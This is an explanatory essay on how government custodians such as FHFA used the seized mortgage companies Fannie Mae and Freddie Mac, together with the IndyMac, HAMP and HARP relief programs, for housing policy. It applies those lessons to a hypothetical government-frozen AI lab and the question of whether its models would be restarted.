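# How Custodians of Seized Firms Are Turned to Government Policy, and What That Means for a Frozen AI Lab

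## What is a custodian of a seized firm, and whom is it meant to serve?

When a government takes control of a private firm, it has to put someone in charge. That may be an agency, an accountant, a court's appointee or a state holding company. The legal titles differ from country to country, but "custodian" is the general word for all of them.

A custodian looks after a seized firm until its future is settled, but may also use the firm to carry out government policy. In September 2008 the US government took over two failing mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and appointed a custodian to repair them. By the following February, Fannie Mae was preparing to help run a national relief program for the Treasury, covering homeowners whose loans it neither owned nor guaranteed. In Fannie Mae's *Form 10-K* for 2008, management warned investors that putting the housing market first would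 probably worsen the results of a company that had just lost $58.7 billion in a year. The custodian had approved a strategy that management expected to delay the repair it was appointed to carry out, which raises the question of whom it was serving.

### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks, which gives the banks money to lend again, but don't lend to home buyers themselves. They pool the loans into mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds paid from the monthly payments on the whole pool. For a fee, they guarantee that investors in the bonds will receive their money even if the borrowers stop paying. The guarantee makes the bonds easier to sell, and some of the benefit reaches borrowers as lower interest rates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2020).

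Congress chartered both companies to keep mortgage money flowing and support home ownership, especially among groups and places that lenders served poorly. But shareholders owned them, and their debts carried an explicit disclaimer of federal backing. Investors widely assumed the government would step in anyway.

A guarantor of home loans gets into trouble when many borrowers default at once and their houses are worth less than they owe. James Lockhart ran the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the regulator that Congress created in July 2008. In *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, his testimony to a House committee that September, Lockhart (2008) described how the two companies had lowered their standards along with the rest of the market. Riskier loans, such as those with thin documentation or interest-only payments, made up roughly a third of their new business in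 the first half of 2007, up from 14 percent in 2005. Then house prices fell. Over the year to mid-2008, Fannie Mae reported losses of $9.7 billion and Freddie Mac $4.7 billion. Together they had $5.3 trillion of debt and guaranteed securities outstanding, including $89 billion of long-term debt due in the second half of 2008, and neither could raise new capital. Lockhart argued that without outside money they could only stop buying loans and sell assets into a weak market, which would have raised mortgage rates and deepened their own losses.

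On 6 September 2008, with the consent of both boards, FHFA placed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship. FHFA's *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships* records that the agency took over the powers of management, directors and shareholders, while the companies kept operating as business corporations. They opened as normal on the Monday, but both chief executives were leaving, lobbying had stopped, and FHFA had ended dividends on the common and existing preferred stock. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion to keep its net worth above zero. In return, it received $1 billion of new senior preferred stock in each company, plus warrants (long-term options) to buy 79.9 percent of the common stock at a nominal price.

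### Kinds of custodian

FHFA became a conservator, which is one of several things it could have been. The main kinds are:

- A conservator keeps a troubled firm operating, protects what it owns and tries to restore it to health.
- A receiver closes the firm, sells what it owns and pays creditors in the order that the law lays down, as far as the money goes. Receiverships are the more common of the two for failed US banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Institution Insolvency* (2009).
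- A trustee runs property for the benefit of other people and owes them a duty to do it properly.
- A state that simply owns the shares needs no special legal office. It votes them and picks the board as any majority shareholder would, sometimes through a holding company set up for the purpose.

In practice, these roles overlap. FHFA is both the regulator and the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The Treasury is their main backer and would also be their majority owner if it used its warrants. When an American bank fails, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation usually acts as receiver and is also the largest creditor, because it has paid the insured depositors.

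The title of conservator also doesn't settle whom a custodian works for. American law provides for another conservator, for a company that does for farm loans roughly what Fannie Mae does for home loans. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Powers and duties of the conservator* (2010), that conservator is also a trustee and must run the company "for the benefit of the creditors and stockholders", wording that was unchanged in a February 2026 copy. By contrast, under the code of conduct that Fannie Mae adopted for its directors in conservatorship, they "have no duties to any person or entity except to the Conservator". They need not consider the interests of the company, its shareholders or its bondholders unless the conservator tells them to. This rule lasted beyond the first few months. Fannie Mae's *Corporate Governance* page, last revised in May 2023, still describes the board's obligations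 as owed solely to FHFA.

So a farm-loan conservator would have to put owners and creditors first, while Fannie Mae's directors may ignore both until they receive other instructions.

### Three parties with different interests

A custodian may serve the firm (with its owners and creditors), the public, or the government of the day. In the first week of September 2008, this distinction hardly mattered for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because almost everyone with a stake in them, apart from shareholders, wanted them to stay open.

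The agreement did not last. Before the takeover both companies were short of capital, and Lockhart thought they might have raised the price of their guarantees and tightened credit standards further than sound lending required. That is sensible for a company trying to rebuild its capital, but it makes mortgages more expensive and harder for families to get in a slump, and the slump gets worse if every lender does the same. The interests of a firm and its shareholders can also conflict. Ending the dividends conserved over $2 billion a year for the companies at the expense of their shareholders, some of which were banks.

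Fannie Mae's management listed five objectives in its annual report: supporting the mortgage market, immediately giving more help to that market and to housing, limiting the Treasury's investment, returning to long-term profit, and protecting taxpayers. Management warned that these objectives conflicted in day-to-day decisions and that the company might do badly on all five. For the time being, the company would concentrate on the mortgage market and housing, a strategy the conservator had approved.

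The public's interests can differ from those of the government of the day, even though ministers and presidents claim to act for the public and often do. An administration has a limited term, gains from relief that voters can see now, and would rather not ask for the money, while taxpayers have to pay any later costs. Under the relief plan of February 2009, Fannie Mae would carry the full cost of easing terms on its own loans, with no reimbursement from the Treasury. But the Treasury had also promised to cover any shortfall in Fannie Mae's net worth. Some of the cost could therefore return to taxpayers as an investment in a troubled company, without anyone having to count it as spending on housing relief.

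Critics came to see this as the conservatorships' real purpose. A Cato working paper with the same title as Lockhart's testimony, *The Conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, accuses FHFA of turning them into "instruments of government housing policy and sources of revenue for Treasury". Whether that was an abuse depends a good deal on what Congress had allowed.

### What the conservator may do

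*Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, section 4617 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, enacted in July 2008, lets FHFA become conservator or receiver "for the purpose of reorganizing, rehabilitating, or winding up" a company's affairs. In either role, FHFA immediately succeeds to all the rights and powers of the company and of its shareholders, officers and directors, and can run the whole business.

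Two provisions describe the conservator's job. Under the first, it may take action "necessary to put the regulated entity in a sound and solvent condition" and appropriate to carry on the business and "preserve and conserve" its assets and property. Most people would expect a conservator to do this. But the passage uses "may", and nothing in it obliges the conservator to finish the repair or sets a deadline for it, whereas a receiver "shall" place the company in liquidation.

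The other provision lets FHFA take any action that the section authorizes and that FHFA determines to be "in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". The Agency is FHFA itself, so a conservator may consider its own interests as well as the company's.

Section 4617 does not define a regulator's interests. FHFA had no shareholders, but the 2008 law had made it responsible for enforcing the companies' housing mission as well as their financial soundness, so it could plausibly treat the state of the housing market as its own concern. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), holding that the conservator may act for its own benefit and, by extension, the public's.

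The clause covers only actions that the section already authorizes. How much this limits the agency depends on how widely one reads "carry on the business", since the business of these two companies is supporting a national mortgage market. FHFA's own rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Powers of the Agency as conservator or receiver*, explicitly supports the wide reading. Under it, the agency may "continue the missions" of a company in its care and ensure that the company's operations foster healthy national housing finance markets. The Congressional Research Service noted that returning a company quickly to its shareholders could conflict with a charter that requires the company to support the mortgage market.

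Congress also tried to keep other agencies from controlling the conservator. As conservator, FHFA is not "subject to the direction or supervision of any other agency", so the Treasury cannot give it orders, at least on paper. But FHFA may still do what the Treasury wants because it agrees with the Treasury or needs its money.

### A test for policy use

A custodian's act can be classed as policy rather than ordinary management if it serves a public aim and a manager acting only for the firm would not have done it. For this test, the firm's interests are its solvency, earnings and assets. If they included the public mission in Fannie Mae's charter, almost any housing program would count as ordinary management.

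Some cases are easy to classify as policy use, such as Fannie Mae's role in the February 2009 plan. It was to keep records on other companies' loans, and to calculate and pay the subsidies due to their borrowers, servicers (the firms that collect the payments) and investors. The Treasury would reimburse its expenses. A manager facing a $58.7 billion loss would hardly have volunteered staff to do that work at cost, though there may have been a faint commercial motive, since fewer foreclosures anywhere would support the value of the houses behind Fannie Mae's own loans.

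Relief on the company's own loans is much harder to classify, because foreclosure is expensive for the lender too. In an invented example, a borrower owes $200,000 on a house that would bring in $120,000 after the costs of foreclosing and selling, so foreclosure loses $80,000. A loan modification, which changes the terms to ones the borrower can afford, costs the lender $40,000 if it works. If the borrower defaults again, the house has meanwhile lost value and the total loss is $90,000. With a success rate of *p*, the expected cost in thousands of dollars is 40*p* + 90(1 − *p*), which is below 80 whenever *p* is above 0.2. A lender that cared only about money should therefore offer the modification if more than one borrower in five will keep up the new payments. Below that rate it is giving money away, as it is whenever it modifies the loan of a borrower who would have caught up without help.

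The verdict therefore depends on numbers that nobody had in early 2009. Fannie Mae admitted that it had little historical data for predicting how borrowers would respond. Lockhart avoided the choice, saying he expected loan modifications to remain a high priority "both as a matter of good business" and in support of the companies' mission.

The timing of a program also doesn't settle whether it was good business or government policy. Fannie Mae announced HomeSaver Advance on 16 June 2008, nearly three months before the takeover. The program offered borrowers who had missed at least three payments an unsecured loan to catch up. This spared Fannie Mae from buying the original loan out of its pool, which Lockhart said both companies were slow to do because they were concerned about their capital. Managers who still answered to shareholders chose this form of relief, which suggests that it made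 business sense. But Lockhart also testified that over the previous year regulators had "actively challenged" both companies to do more about foreclosures, so the choice was not entirely free. By February 2009 Fannie Mae had opened the program to qualified borrowers regardless of how many payments they had missed. That expansion was probably part business and part policy, in proportions that are hard to recover.

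Management warned in a securities filing that its focus on housing would probably worsen results, which is some evidence that the company had by then gone beyond its own interest. The warning deserves limited weight, because companies have good legal reasons to mention every possible harm in such filings.

### Why ask about a frozen AI lab?

The same questions would arise if a government took over an AI company to stop its work. A frozen AI lab is a lab under state control whose training runs are stopped and whose most capable models are switched off, with the model weights kept. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as files, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. A restart is any return of those models to use, from limited access for one government department to full public service, or any new training. No AI lab is known to have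 been taken into custody, so any answer has to draw on other seized firms.

The mortgage companies are an imperfect guide to a frozen lab, because FHFA took them over to keep them running. The freeze itself meets the test for policy use, since no manager acting only for the lab would switch off its best products. Fannie Mae's financial interest was at least a reason to hold back on public programs, whereas a frozen lab's would be a reason to restart. A government that wanted the models for defense or economic growth would also push for a restart.

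Wording borrowed from section 4617 would not help much. A custodian with those powers could keep the weights locked away and justify that as conserving the assets. It could also switch the models back on, because an idle lab earns nothing and the custodian's job is to make the firm "sound and solvent".

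## How did Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac come to run mortgage relief programs?

The relief programs that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran from 2009 grew out of an experiment at IndyMac, another seized firm. IndyMac was a savings bank in Pasadena, California, that made many loans to people who had shown little proof of income. Federal regulators closed it on 11 July 2008, eight weeks before FHFA took over the two mortgage companies. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, became receiver of the old bank and conservator of a new one, IndyMac Federal, which kept the business running.

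### The experiment at IndyMac

The FDIC took over servicing about 653,000 mortgages, which included dealing with borrowers who fell behind. More than 60,000 of the loans were over 60 days late, in foreclosure or otherwise not being paid. The bank owned only 7 percent of the mortgages. The rest belonged to outside investors, including Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the bank's contracts with them still applied. In testimony to a House committee on the FDIC's behalf, *The Private Sector and Government Response to the Mortgage Foreclosure Crisis*, Krimminger (2009) explained that most such contracts let a servicer ease the terms of a loan if that would bring in more than foreclosing.

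Servicers normally modified loans case by case, which was slow. The program that the FDIC (2008) announced on 20 August used a formula. Staff set the monthly payment, including property taxes and insurance, at 38 percent of the borrower's pre-tax income, then changed the loan terms to produce that payment. They could hold the interest rate below the market rate for five years. The rate would then rise by no more than one percentage point a year and never exceed the market rate on the day of the modification. Borrowers got an offer only if it raised the value of the loan to IndyMac Federal or to the investors who owned it.

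The FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, had called for large-scale loan modifications since 2007, and she was able to try them at IndyMac. By 20 November 2008, the bank had sent out more than 23,000 offers and completed more than 5,300 modifications, according to the FDIC. National Mortgage News' *FDIC Offers Loan Mod Kit to Servicers* reported that the average payment fell by $380 a month, or 23 percent. Completed modifications reached about 12,500 by March 2009, when the FDIC sold the bank, and more than 23,500 by December. By then, a quarter of the modified loans were at least 60 days late again or in foreclosure. During the program, the FDIC lowered its target for mortgage payments from 38 to 31 percent of income. Krimminger testified that the monthly rate of new defaults then fell, even though the economy was worsening in many places where IndyMac had lent.

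Bair wanted the whole industry to copy the program. The FDIC published a guide for other servicers, and in the autumn of 2008 it proposed to the Treasury a national version in which the government would share the loss if a modified loan failed. The Treasury eventually chose cash incentives instead and asked for more proof of income. But it kept the 31 percent target, the order in which servicers made concessions, and the comparison with foreclosure.

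### A duty to help homeowners

On 3 October 2008 Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, best known for the money it gave the Treasury to rescue banks. Section 110 of the act, which the U.S. Code titles *Assistance to homeowners*, applies to three "federal property managers". One is FHFA, "in its capacity as conservator" of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The other two are the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, for certain mortgages they hold.

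Each manager had 60 days to start a plan that "seeks to maximize assistance for homeowners" and had to report its modifications and foreclosures to Congress every 30 days. Under the section, a manager may change a loan by, for example, lowering the interest rate or cutting the principal, though FHFA later resisted principal cuts.

The conservatorship rules, which Congress had passed only in July, let FHFA decide how much weight to give homeowners. Within a month of the takeover, FHFA also had a legal duty to help them, which makes it harder to argue that it strayed from its role when it used the companies for foreclosure relief. But Section 110, which imposes this duty, does not override any other, so FHFA still had to consider preserving the companies' assets. Managers must also consider "net present value to the taxpayer", meaning what all the future gains and costs to the public are worth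 today.

A taxpayer's interest can differ from a company's. Suppose Fannie Mae avoids a foreclosure, which supports the price of the house next door, and a government agency insures the loan on that second house. Taxpayers gain from the effect on both houses, while Fannie Mae gains only from the first. In practice the two interests were fairly close, because the Treasury had promised to cover any shortfall in Fannie Mae's net worth.

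FHFA (2008) acknowledged that its first plan under section 110, dated 2 December 2008, drew heavily on the FDIC's work at IndyMac. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would offer streamlined loan modifications that set payments at 38 percent of income, and they suspended foreclosures on owner-occupied homes from 26 November to 9 January while servicers prepared. FHFA also wrote to the servicers and trustees of about $180 billion of private mortgage-backed securities that the companies had bought as investments, urging them to adopt the same terms.

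The suspension immediately reduced completed foreclosure sales, from 14,408 in November to 3,430 in December, according to FHFA's *Federal Property Managers Report No. 4* (2009). Loan modifications were much slower to expand. The companies completed 8,688 in December, about three times the monthly average for 2007, but by then nearly 926,000 of their loans were at least 60 days late, so they were helping fewer than one in a hundred delinquent borrowers a month.

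### How a HAMP modification worked

President Obama announced a much larger effort in February 2009, and the Treasury published the rules on 4 March. The Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) had a budget of $75 billion and was meant to help three to four million households. FHFA, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac all helped design it.

The program was for people living in their own homes who had taken out their mortgage by 1 January 2009, owed no more than $729,750 on a single-unit property, and were paying more than 31 percent of their gross income. They had to be in default or in danger of it. For each eligible borrower the servicer went through the following steps:

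1. Multiply gross monthly income by 31 percent and subtract property taxes and insurance. The result is the amount available for principal and interest.
2. Lower the interest rate until the payment fits, but not below 2 percent.
3. If the payment is still too high, stretch the loan to as long as 40 years.
4. If that isn't enough, set part of the principal aside until the end of the loan.
5. Compare the expected value of the modified loan with that of the unmodified one (the net-present-value test). If the modified loan is worth more, offer it.
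6. Put the borrower on the new payment for a 90-day trial, with any foreclosure on hold. If the borrower keeps up and the documents are in order, make the change permanent.

After five years the servicer could start raising the interest rate, up to the market rate at the time of the modification.

A hypothetical couple earns $5,000 a month before tax and owes $260,000 at 6.5 percent, with 27 years to go. They pay $1,704 a month in principal and interest and $350 in taxes and insurance, for a total of $2,054, or 41 percent of their income. HAMP's target for them is $1,550, which leaves $1,200 for principal and interest. Cutting the rate to about 3.2 percent brings the loan payment down to that amount, so the servicer stops at that step.

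A couple with the same income and a debt of $340,000 would still pay $1,359 a month toward the loan at 2 percent, so the servicer would have to extend the loan from 27 years to 32. If they owed $420,000, they would still pay $1,272 a month at 2 percent over 40 years, so the servicer would then defer about $24,000 of the principal.

The net-present-value test depends on guesses about what borrowers will do. At a market rate of 5 percent, the first couple's modified payments are worth about $240,000 today if they keep paying. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that they will, and that otherwise the lender forecloses later and recovers $135,000. The expected value of the modified loan is then 0.7 × $240,000 + 0.3 × $135,000, or $208,500.

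Without a modification, the couple might have a 30 percent chance of recovering and repaying the full $260,000. If they don't recover, the lender forecloses now and gets $150,000. The unmodified loan is therefore worth an expected $183,000, and the couple passes the test. If their chance of recovering were 60 percent, the unmodified loan would be worth $216,000 and they would fail. The test was thus supposed to screen out people who didn't need help as well as people whom help couldn't save.

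A servicer might not modify a loan even when doing so made sense for the loan's owner, because the servicer had to do the work and the owner got most of the benefit. HAMP therefore paid servicers $1,000 for each completed modification and up to $1,000 a year for three years if the borrower stayed in the program. *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation of HAMP, puts the ordinary servicing fee on a $200,000 loan at only about $400 to $1,000 a year. Borrowers who kept up their payments earned up to $1,000 a year off their principal for five years. The program paid an extra $500 to the servicer and $1,500 to the loan's owner if they modified a loan before the borrower had missed a payment.

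### Who paid for the lower payments

When a private investor owned the loan, the investor bore the cost of bringing the payment down to 38 percent of income. The Treasury then matched what the investor spent on getting it from 38 to 31 percent. When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac owned the loan, the company bore all of it. For the couple owing $260,000, the monthly relief of $504 would divide up like this:

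| Part of the cut | If a private investor owns the loan | If Fannie Mae owns the loan |
|---|---|---|
| From $2,054 to $1,900 (38% of income) | Investor $154 | Fannie Mae $154 |
| From $1,900 to $1,550 (31% of income) | Investor $175, Treasury $175 | Fannie Mae $350 |
| Total over five years | Investor $19,800, Treasury $10,500 | Fannie Mae $30,300 |

Private investors could also get a payment from the government to cover probable losses if house prices kept falling.

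The administration prepared for the companies to lose more money. Along with the relief plan, the Treasury doubled the capital it promised each company to $200 billion. It said this would help keep mortgage rates low by strengthening confidence in the companies. That was probably true, but the larger promise also left more room for losses from mortgage relief.

### Refinancing for people who owed too much

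HAMP did little for borrowers who were still managing their payments. Many had loans at 6 or 7 percent and could have saved money by refinancing, or replacing the old loan with a new one at a lower rate, but falling house prices prevented them. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could generally buy a loan for more than 80 percent of a house's value only if someone else, usually a mortgage insurer, covered part of the risk, and insurers had become less willing to do this.

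The Home Affordable Refinance Program (HARP) addressed this and was entirely a Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac program. Homeowners qualified if one of the two companies already owned or guaranteed their loan, they had a solid payment record, and they owed between 80 and 105 percent of the value of their house. Most did not have to buy new mortgage insurance. The administration expected the program to reach four to five million households.

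A homeowner who owes $220,000 on a house now worth $210,000 has a loan-to-value ratio of 105 percent. To refinance in the ordinary way without mortgage insurance, the homeowner would have to pay $52,000 in cash to bring the loan down to $168,000. Under HARP, the homeowner could refinance the whole $220,000. Lowering the interest rate from 6.5 to 5 percent on a 30-year loan of that size would save about $210 a month.

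FHFA argued that this was good for the companies too. They already carried the risk that the homeowner would default, and a smaller payment made default less likely. FHFA therefore considered a HARP refinancing "akin to a loan modification", which the companies could do without breaching their charters or starting a new line of business. Formally, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had asked for permission and FHFA had granted it. But there was probably little negotiation, since FHFA held all the powers of their boards and the White House had already announced the program.

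The limit of 105 percent soon proved too low. If the house in the example fell to $190,000, the ratio would be 116 percent and the homeowner would no longer qualify. During 2009 the companies raised the limit to 125 percent, the figure given in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (DiVenti, 2009), a policy brief for the US housing department. That still left out homeowners in the places where prices had fallen furthest.

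Lenders were also reluctant to refinance underwater borrowers, who owe more than their house is worth. A lender that sells a mortgage to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac promises that the loan meets their standards. If the borrower defaults and the company finds a fault in the paperwork, it can make the lender buy the loan back. After 2008, the companies enforced this right aggressively to recover some of their losses. A bank that refinanced an underwater borrower would be making new promises about a loan with a high chance of default, in return for an ordinary fee. Many banks decided the fee wasn't worth the risk, and by the late summer of 2011 fewer than a million households had refinanced through HARP.

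In October 2011 FHFA removed the loan-to-value ceiling for new fixed-rate HARP loans and had the companies give up much of their right to make lenders buy HARP loans back. Participation rose sharply, and FHFA extended the program several times.

Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2023), in *Mortgage Refinancing, Consumer Spending, and Competition*, measured HARP's effect by comparing eligible borrowers with similar ineligible ones, before and after the program began. They found that HARP significantly increased refinancing. More than three million borrowers used it, cutting their interest rates by nearly 1.5 percentage points on average, which saves close to $3,000 a year on a $200,000 debt. Borrowers then spent more on things like cars.

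The same study also found that weak competition held back the program, which FHFA justified as protecting the companies. The companies' own protections against bad loans left a borrower's existing servicer with less buyback risk than a rival would face, so it could charge more than in an open market. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this reduced take-up by about 10 to 20 percent.

### Working for the Treasury

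Many troubled loans belonged to banks or private investors, and HAMP needed an administrator for those too. The Treasury had no staff or systems for dealing with mortgage servicers, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dealt with thousands of them every day. So the Treasury hired both companies as financial agents, which are private firms that do government work under contract.

Fannie Mae became the administrator, record-keeper and paying agent, according to *The FDIC's Loan Modification Program* (2010), a review by the FDIC's inspector general. Freddie Mac became the compliance agent and checked whether servicers followed the rules.

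Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bore the cost of the program for loans they owned or guaranteed, and acted as contractors spending the Treasury's money on all other loans. Servicers of those other loans could choose whether to sign up, and 38 had done so by August 2009. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's own loans took part automatically. With these loans included, the program covered more than 85 percent of the mortgage market.

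This was a fast way to build a national program, but it created a conflict of interest. Freddie Mac was now inspecting large banks on the Treasury's behalf while relying on them to sell it loans and service the ones it had, so it had a reason to avoid falling out with them. A public body set up for the purpose would not have had that conflict, but it would have taken much longer to start work.

### How many people HAMP helped

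In August 2009 the Treasury reported that servicers had started more than 230,000 trial modifications under HAMP and that the program was on course to help three to four million homeowners. It fell well short of that number. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that HAMP led to about one million additional permanent modifications by the end of 2012, its original closing date.

HAMP's effect is hard to measure because servicers would have modified some of the loans anyway. Agarwal and colleagues used records on 34 million mortgages from large banks, about 64 percent of the national total. About 23 million of these had the details they needed. HAMP at first excluded homes that the owner rented out or left empty, so the researchers used the owners of those homes as a comparison group. Before the program, these borrowers and owner-occupiers had similar credit scores, interest rates and loan-to-value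 ratios. The researchers measured how modifications and foreclosures changed for owner-occupiers after March 2009, then subtracted the change for the comparison group over the same period.

They found that:

- HAMP raised the share of eligible loans that got a permanent modification by about 0.57 percentage points a year. Over 45 months and some 45 million potentially eligible loans, this comes to roughly one million.
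- Private modifications fell only slightly in response, so each HAMP modification added about 0.84 to the total.
- The annual foreclosure rate fell by 0.37 percentage points, or about 600,000 foreclosures over the period. That is 0.55 fewer foreclosures for each HAMP modification.
- There was no sign that many borrowers stopped paying on purpose in order to qualify.

Owner-occupiers might still differ from landlords in ways that the data don't capture, so the researchers also compared owner-occupiers whose debts were just below the $729,750 limit with those whose debts were just above it. The results were similar. The study covers only the first three years or so, and the researchers acknowledge that some foreclosures may have been delayed rather than prevented.

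Part of the shortfall arose because only about 53 percent of trial modifications became permanent. A larger part came from a few big servicers that modified loans at half the rate of the others, a gap that differences in their borrowers could not explain. These servicers had been slow before HAMP too, with fewer and less well-trained staff, and the incentive payments did not change that. If they had matched their more active competitors, there would have been about 70 percent more permanent modifications. That would still have been only about 1.7 million, so the original target was probably too optimistic regardless of what the servicers did.

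### How far the programs served the firms

The agency work for the Treasury easily meets the test for policy use, since a manager acting only for the companies would not have taken it on. The IndyMac program mostly does not meet it, because the FDIC made offers only where it expected them to bring in more than foreclosure. Bair clearly hoped to influence the rest of the industry, but if the FDIC's estimates were right, that aim cost the bank's creditors and investors nothing.

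HARP was also closer to ordinary business than its political launch suggests. A company that has guaranteed a loan wants the borrower to have a lower payment and takes on little new risk by allowing it. The main losers were investors in the mortgage-backed securities, who got their money back early and had to reinvest it at lower rates. They included the government, since the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had bought more than $567 billion of the companies' securities by May 2009.

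But the companies were also investors, with portfolios of $768 billion at Fannie Mae and $749 billion at Freddie Mac at the end of 2008, according to DiVenti. They would lose interest on those holdings whenever a borrower refinanced. Fannie Mae's outstanding guaranteed securities were about three times the size of its portfolio, while Freddie Mac's were only about twice the size, so HARP was probably a better deal for Fannie Mae. Both companies also bore the cost of giving up the right to return bad loans. A purely commercial manager might well have offered something like HARP, but on less generous terms.

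HAMP is the hardest case. The net-present-value test should have limited it to modifications that paid for themselves, and the evaluation gives this some support. If each modification prevented 0.55 foreclosures on Fannie Mae's loans, and each foreclosure would have lost $110,000 as in the couple's case, each modification would save about $60,000 and cost about $30,000 in lower payments.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had more to gain than a typical lender from preventing foreclosures, because fewer foreclosures support house prices. A small bank can ignore this effect because other lenders hold most of the loans nearby, but the two companies accounted for nearly 44 percent of all US mortgage debt.

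The government seems to have used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for policy when it had them cut borrowers' payments from 38 to 31 percent of income. FHFA had settled on 38 percent in November 2008, and the companies were already modifying loans on that basis when the Treasury asked for 31. The Treasury paid private investors half the cost of the further cut, presumably because it thought they would not make it otherwise. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to make the same cut without any contribution from the Treasury.

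On the other hand, the FDIC went to 31 percent at IndyMac with no federal subsidy, and later required the buyers of other failed banks to offer the same or join HAMP. The FDIC shared those buyers' losses, so its own money was at stake. For the couple in the example, the extra cut would cost Fannie Mae $350 a month, or $21,000 over five years. If Fannie Mae lost $110,000 on each foreclosure, the extra cut would pay for itself only if it saved about 19 more homes per hundred modified loans. Krimminger testified that defaults fell after the change, which suggests that deeper cuts helped, but he did not say by how much.

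## When did the conservator refuse a policy request, and did the refusal last?

In 2012 the Treasury asked FHFA to let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer principal reduction, which means canceling part of a mortgage that is larger than the house is worth. Edward DeMarco, FHFA's acting director, refused on 31 July, although FHFA accepted lower interest rates, longer loans and deferred debt as ways to help borrowers. The refusal lasted almost four years, and his successor then relaxed it for only a small group of borrowers.

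The request could have affected many borrowers. FHFA's *Review of Options Available for Underwater Borrowers and Principal Forgiveness*, published with the agency's decision, reported that about 4.6 million borrowers with loans backed by the two companies were underwater at the end of 2011. About 80 percent of them were still paying on time.

### Forgiving debt or deferring it

Under HAMP, servicers could defer part of the principal, which is called forbearance. The borrower paid no interest on that part but still owed it. In 2010 the Treasury added a version of HAMP for loans above 115 percent of the house's value, in which the servicer forgave principal before changing the other terms. Both versions had the same target monthly payment, so forgiveness could prevent more defaults than forbearance only if owing less made borrowers more willing to keep paying.

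Suppose a borrower owes $280,000 on a house worth $200,000. The company can either defer $50,000 of the debt (forbearance) or forgive it. If the borrower defaults, the company recovers $180,000 either way. If the borrower keeps paying, the remaining $230,000 is worth its full amount to the company. With forbearance, the company also collects the $50,000 many years later, which might be worth $20,000 today. If 60 percent of such borrowers keep paying, the loan with forbearance is worth 0.6 × $250,000 + 0.4 × $180,000, or $222,000. Forgiveness would have to raise the share who keep paying to 84 percent to match that.

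A subsidy changes the result for the company. In January 2012 the Treasury tripled its payments to investors who forgave principal and offered them to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the first time. The new rates ranged from 18 to 63 cents per dollar forgiven. The company in the example would get 45 cents per dollar, or $22,500 in total, if the borrower kept paying. Forgiveness would then be worth $223,500 to the company even if it prevented no defaults. But the company would gain only $1,500 while the Treasury spent an expected $13,500, so taxpayers would be $12,000 worse off overall.

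### FHFA's calculation

DeMarco had first refused in January 2012, before the new subsidies. In a letter to Congress, FHFA (2012) offered to reconsider if enough money became available from elsewhere. When the Treasury made its offer, FHFA's staff ran the companies' loans one by one through the Treasury's own net-present-value model. They started with a simple comparison of forgiveness and forbearance, then added HAMP's rules and picked the best option for each loan. The technical appendix from FHFA includes these results, which are rounded:

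| Scenario | Loans | Gain to the companies | Treasury subsidy | Gain to taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison, no subsidy | 1,406,000 | −$3.3 billion | None | −$3.3 billion |
| Simple comparison, more forgiveness, with subsidy | 1,406,000 | $6.7 billion | $13.2 billion | −$6.5 billion |
| HAMP rules, first estimate of incomes | 497,000 | $3.1 billion | $3.1 billion | About zero |
| HAMP rules, second estimate of incomes | 497,000 | $3.6 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.0 billion |
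| Second estimate, leaving out borrowers at least 12 payments behind | 282,000 | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Second estimate, half of borrowers take part | 248,000 | $1.8 billion | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Second estimate, 15 percent take part | 74,000 | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |

FHFA didn't know what borrowers currently earned, and whether taxpayers gained at all depended on which estimate it used. Even under the favorable estimate, $825 million of the $952 million gain (rounded to $1.0 billion in the table) came from borrowers who were more than a year behind on their payments, whom servicers had little chance of helping. The model also probably overstated the benefit, because it treated all the forgiveness as immediate although borrowers would receive it over three years. Setting up the program would cost the companies another $70 million to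 $90 million and take a year or more.

DeMarco also worried that borrowers who could afford their mortgages would stop paying, or claim hardship, to get their debt cut. FHFA calculated how many such borrowers it would take to cancel the gain to taxpayers. If half of eligible borrowers took part, the gain would be about $500 million. Some 9,000 such borrowers would cancel that if they were forgiven an average of $54,000 each. At $26,000, the average for borrowers who were still paying, it would take 19,000. If only 15 percent of eligible borrowers took part, as few as 3,000 would be enough.

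About 1.4 million borrowers who were up to date might have qualified by falling behind, so even 19,000 was only 1.3 percent of them. These were break-even figures, and FHFA did not predict how many borrowers would fall behind on purpose. The figures were low mainly because the expected gain was small.

### Whose money counted

In his decision letter to the Senate banking committee's leaders, published by FHFA (2012), DeMarco cited FHFA's duties to conserve the companies' assets, support the mortgage market and help homeowners. Because taxpayers were now supplying the companies' capital, he took the duty to conserve assets to mean minimizing taxpayers' losses. He therefore counted the Treasury's subsidy as a cost.

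The companies themselves stood to gain between $0.5 billion and $1.8 billion in FHFA's more realistic scenarios. It would have taken 14,000 to 126,000 borrowers gaming the program to wipe out that gain. A manager working only for Fannie Mae might well have accepted the Treasury's money, so DeMarco's refusal was partly a policy choice to protect taxpayers, even at some possible cost to the companies in his care.

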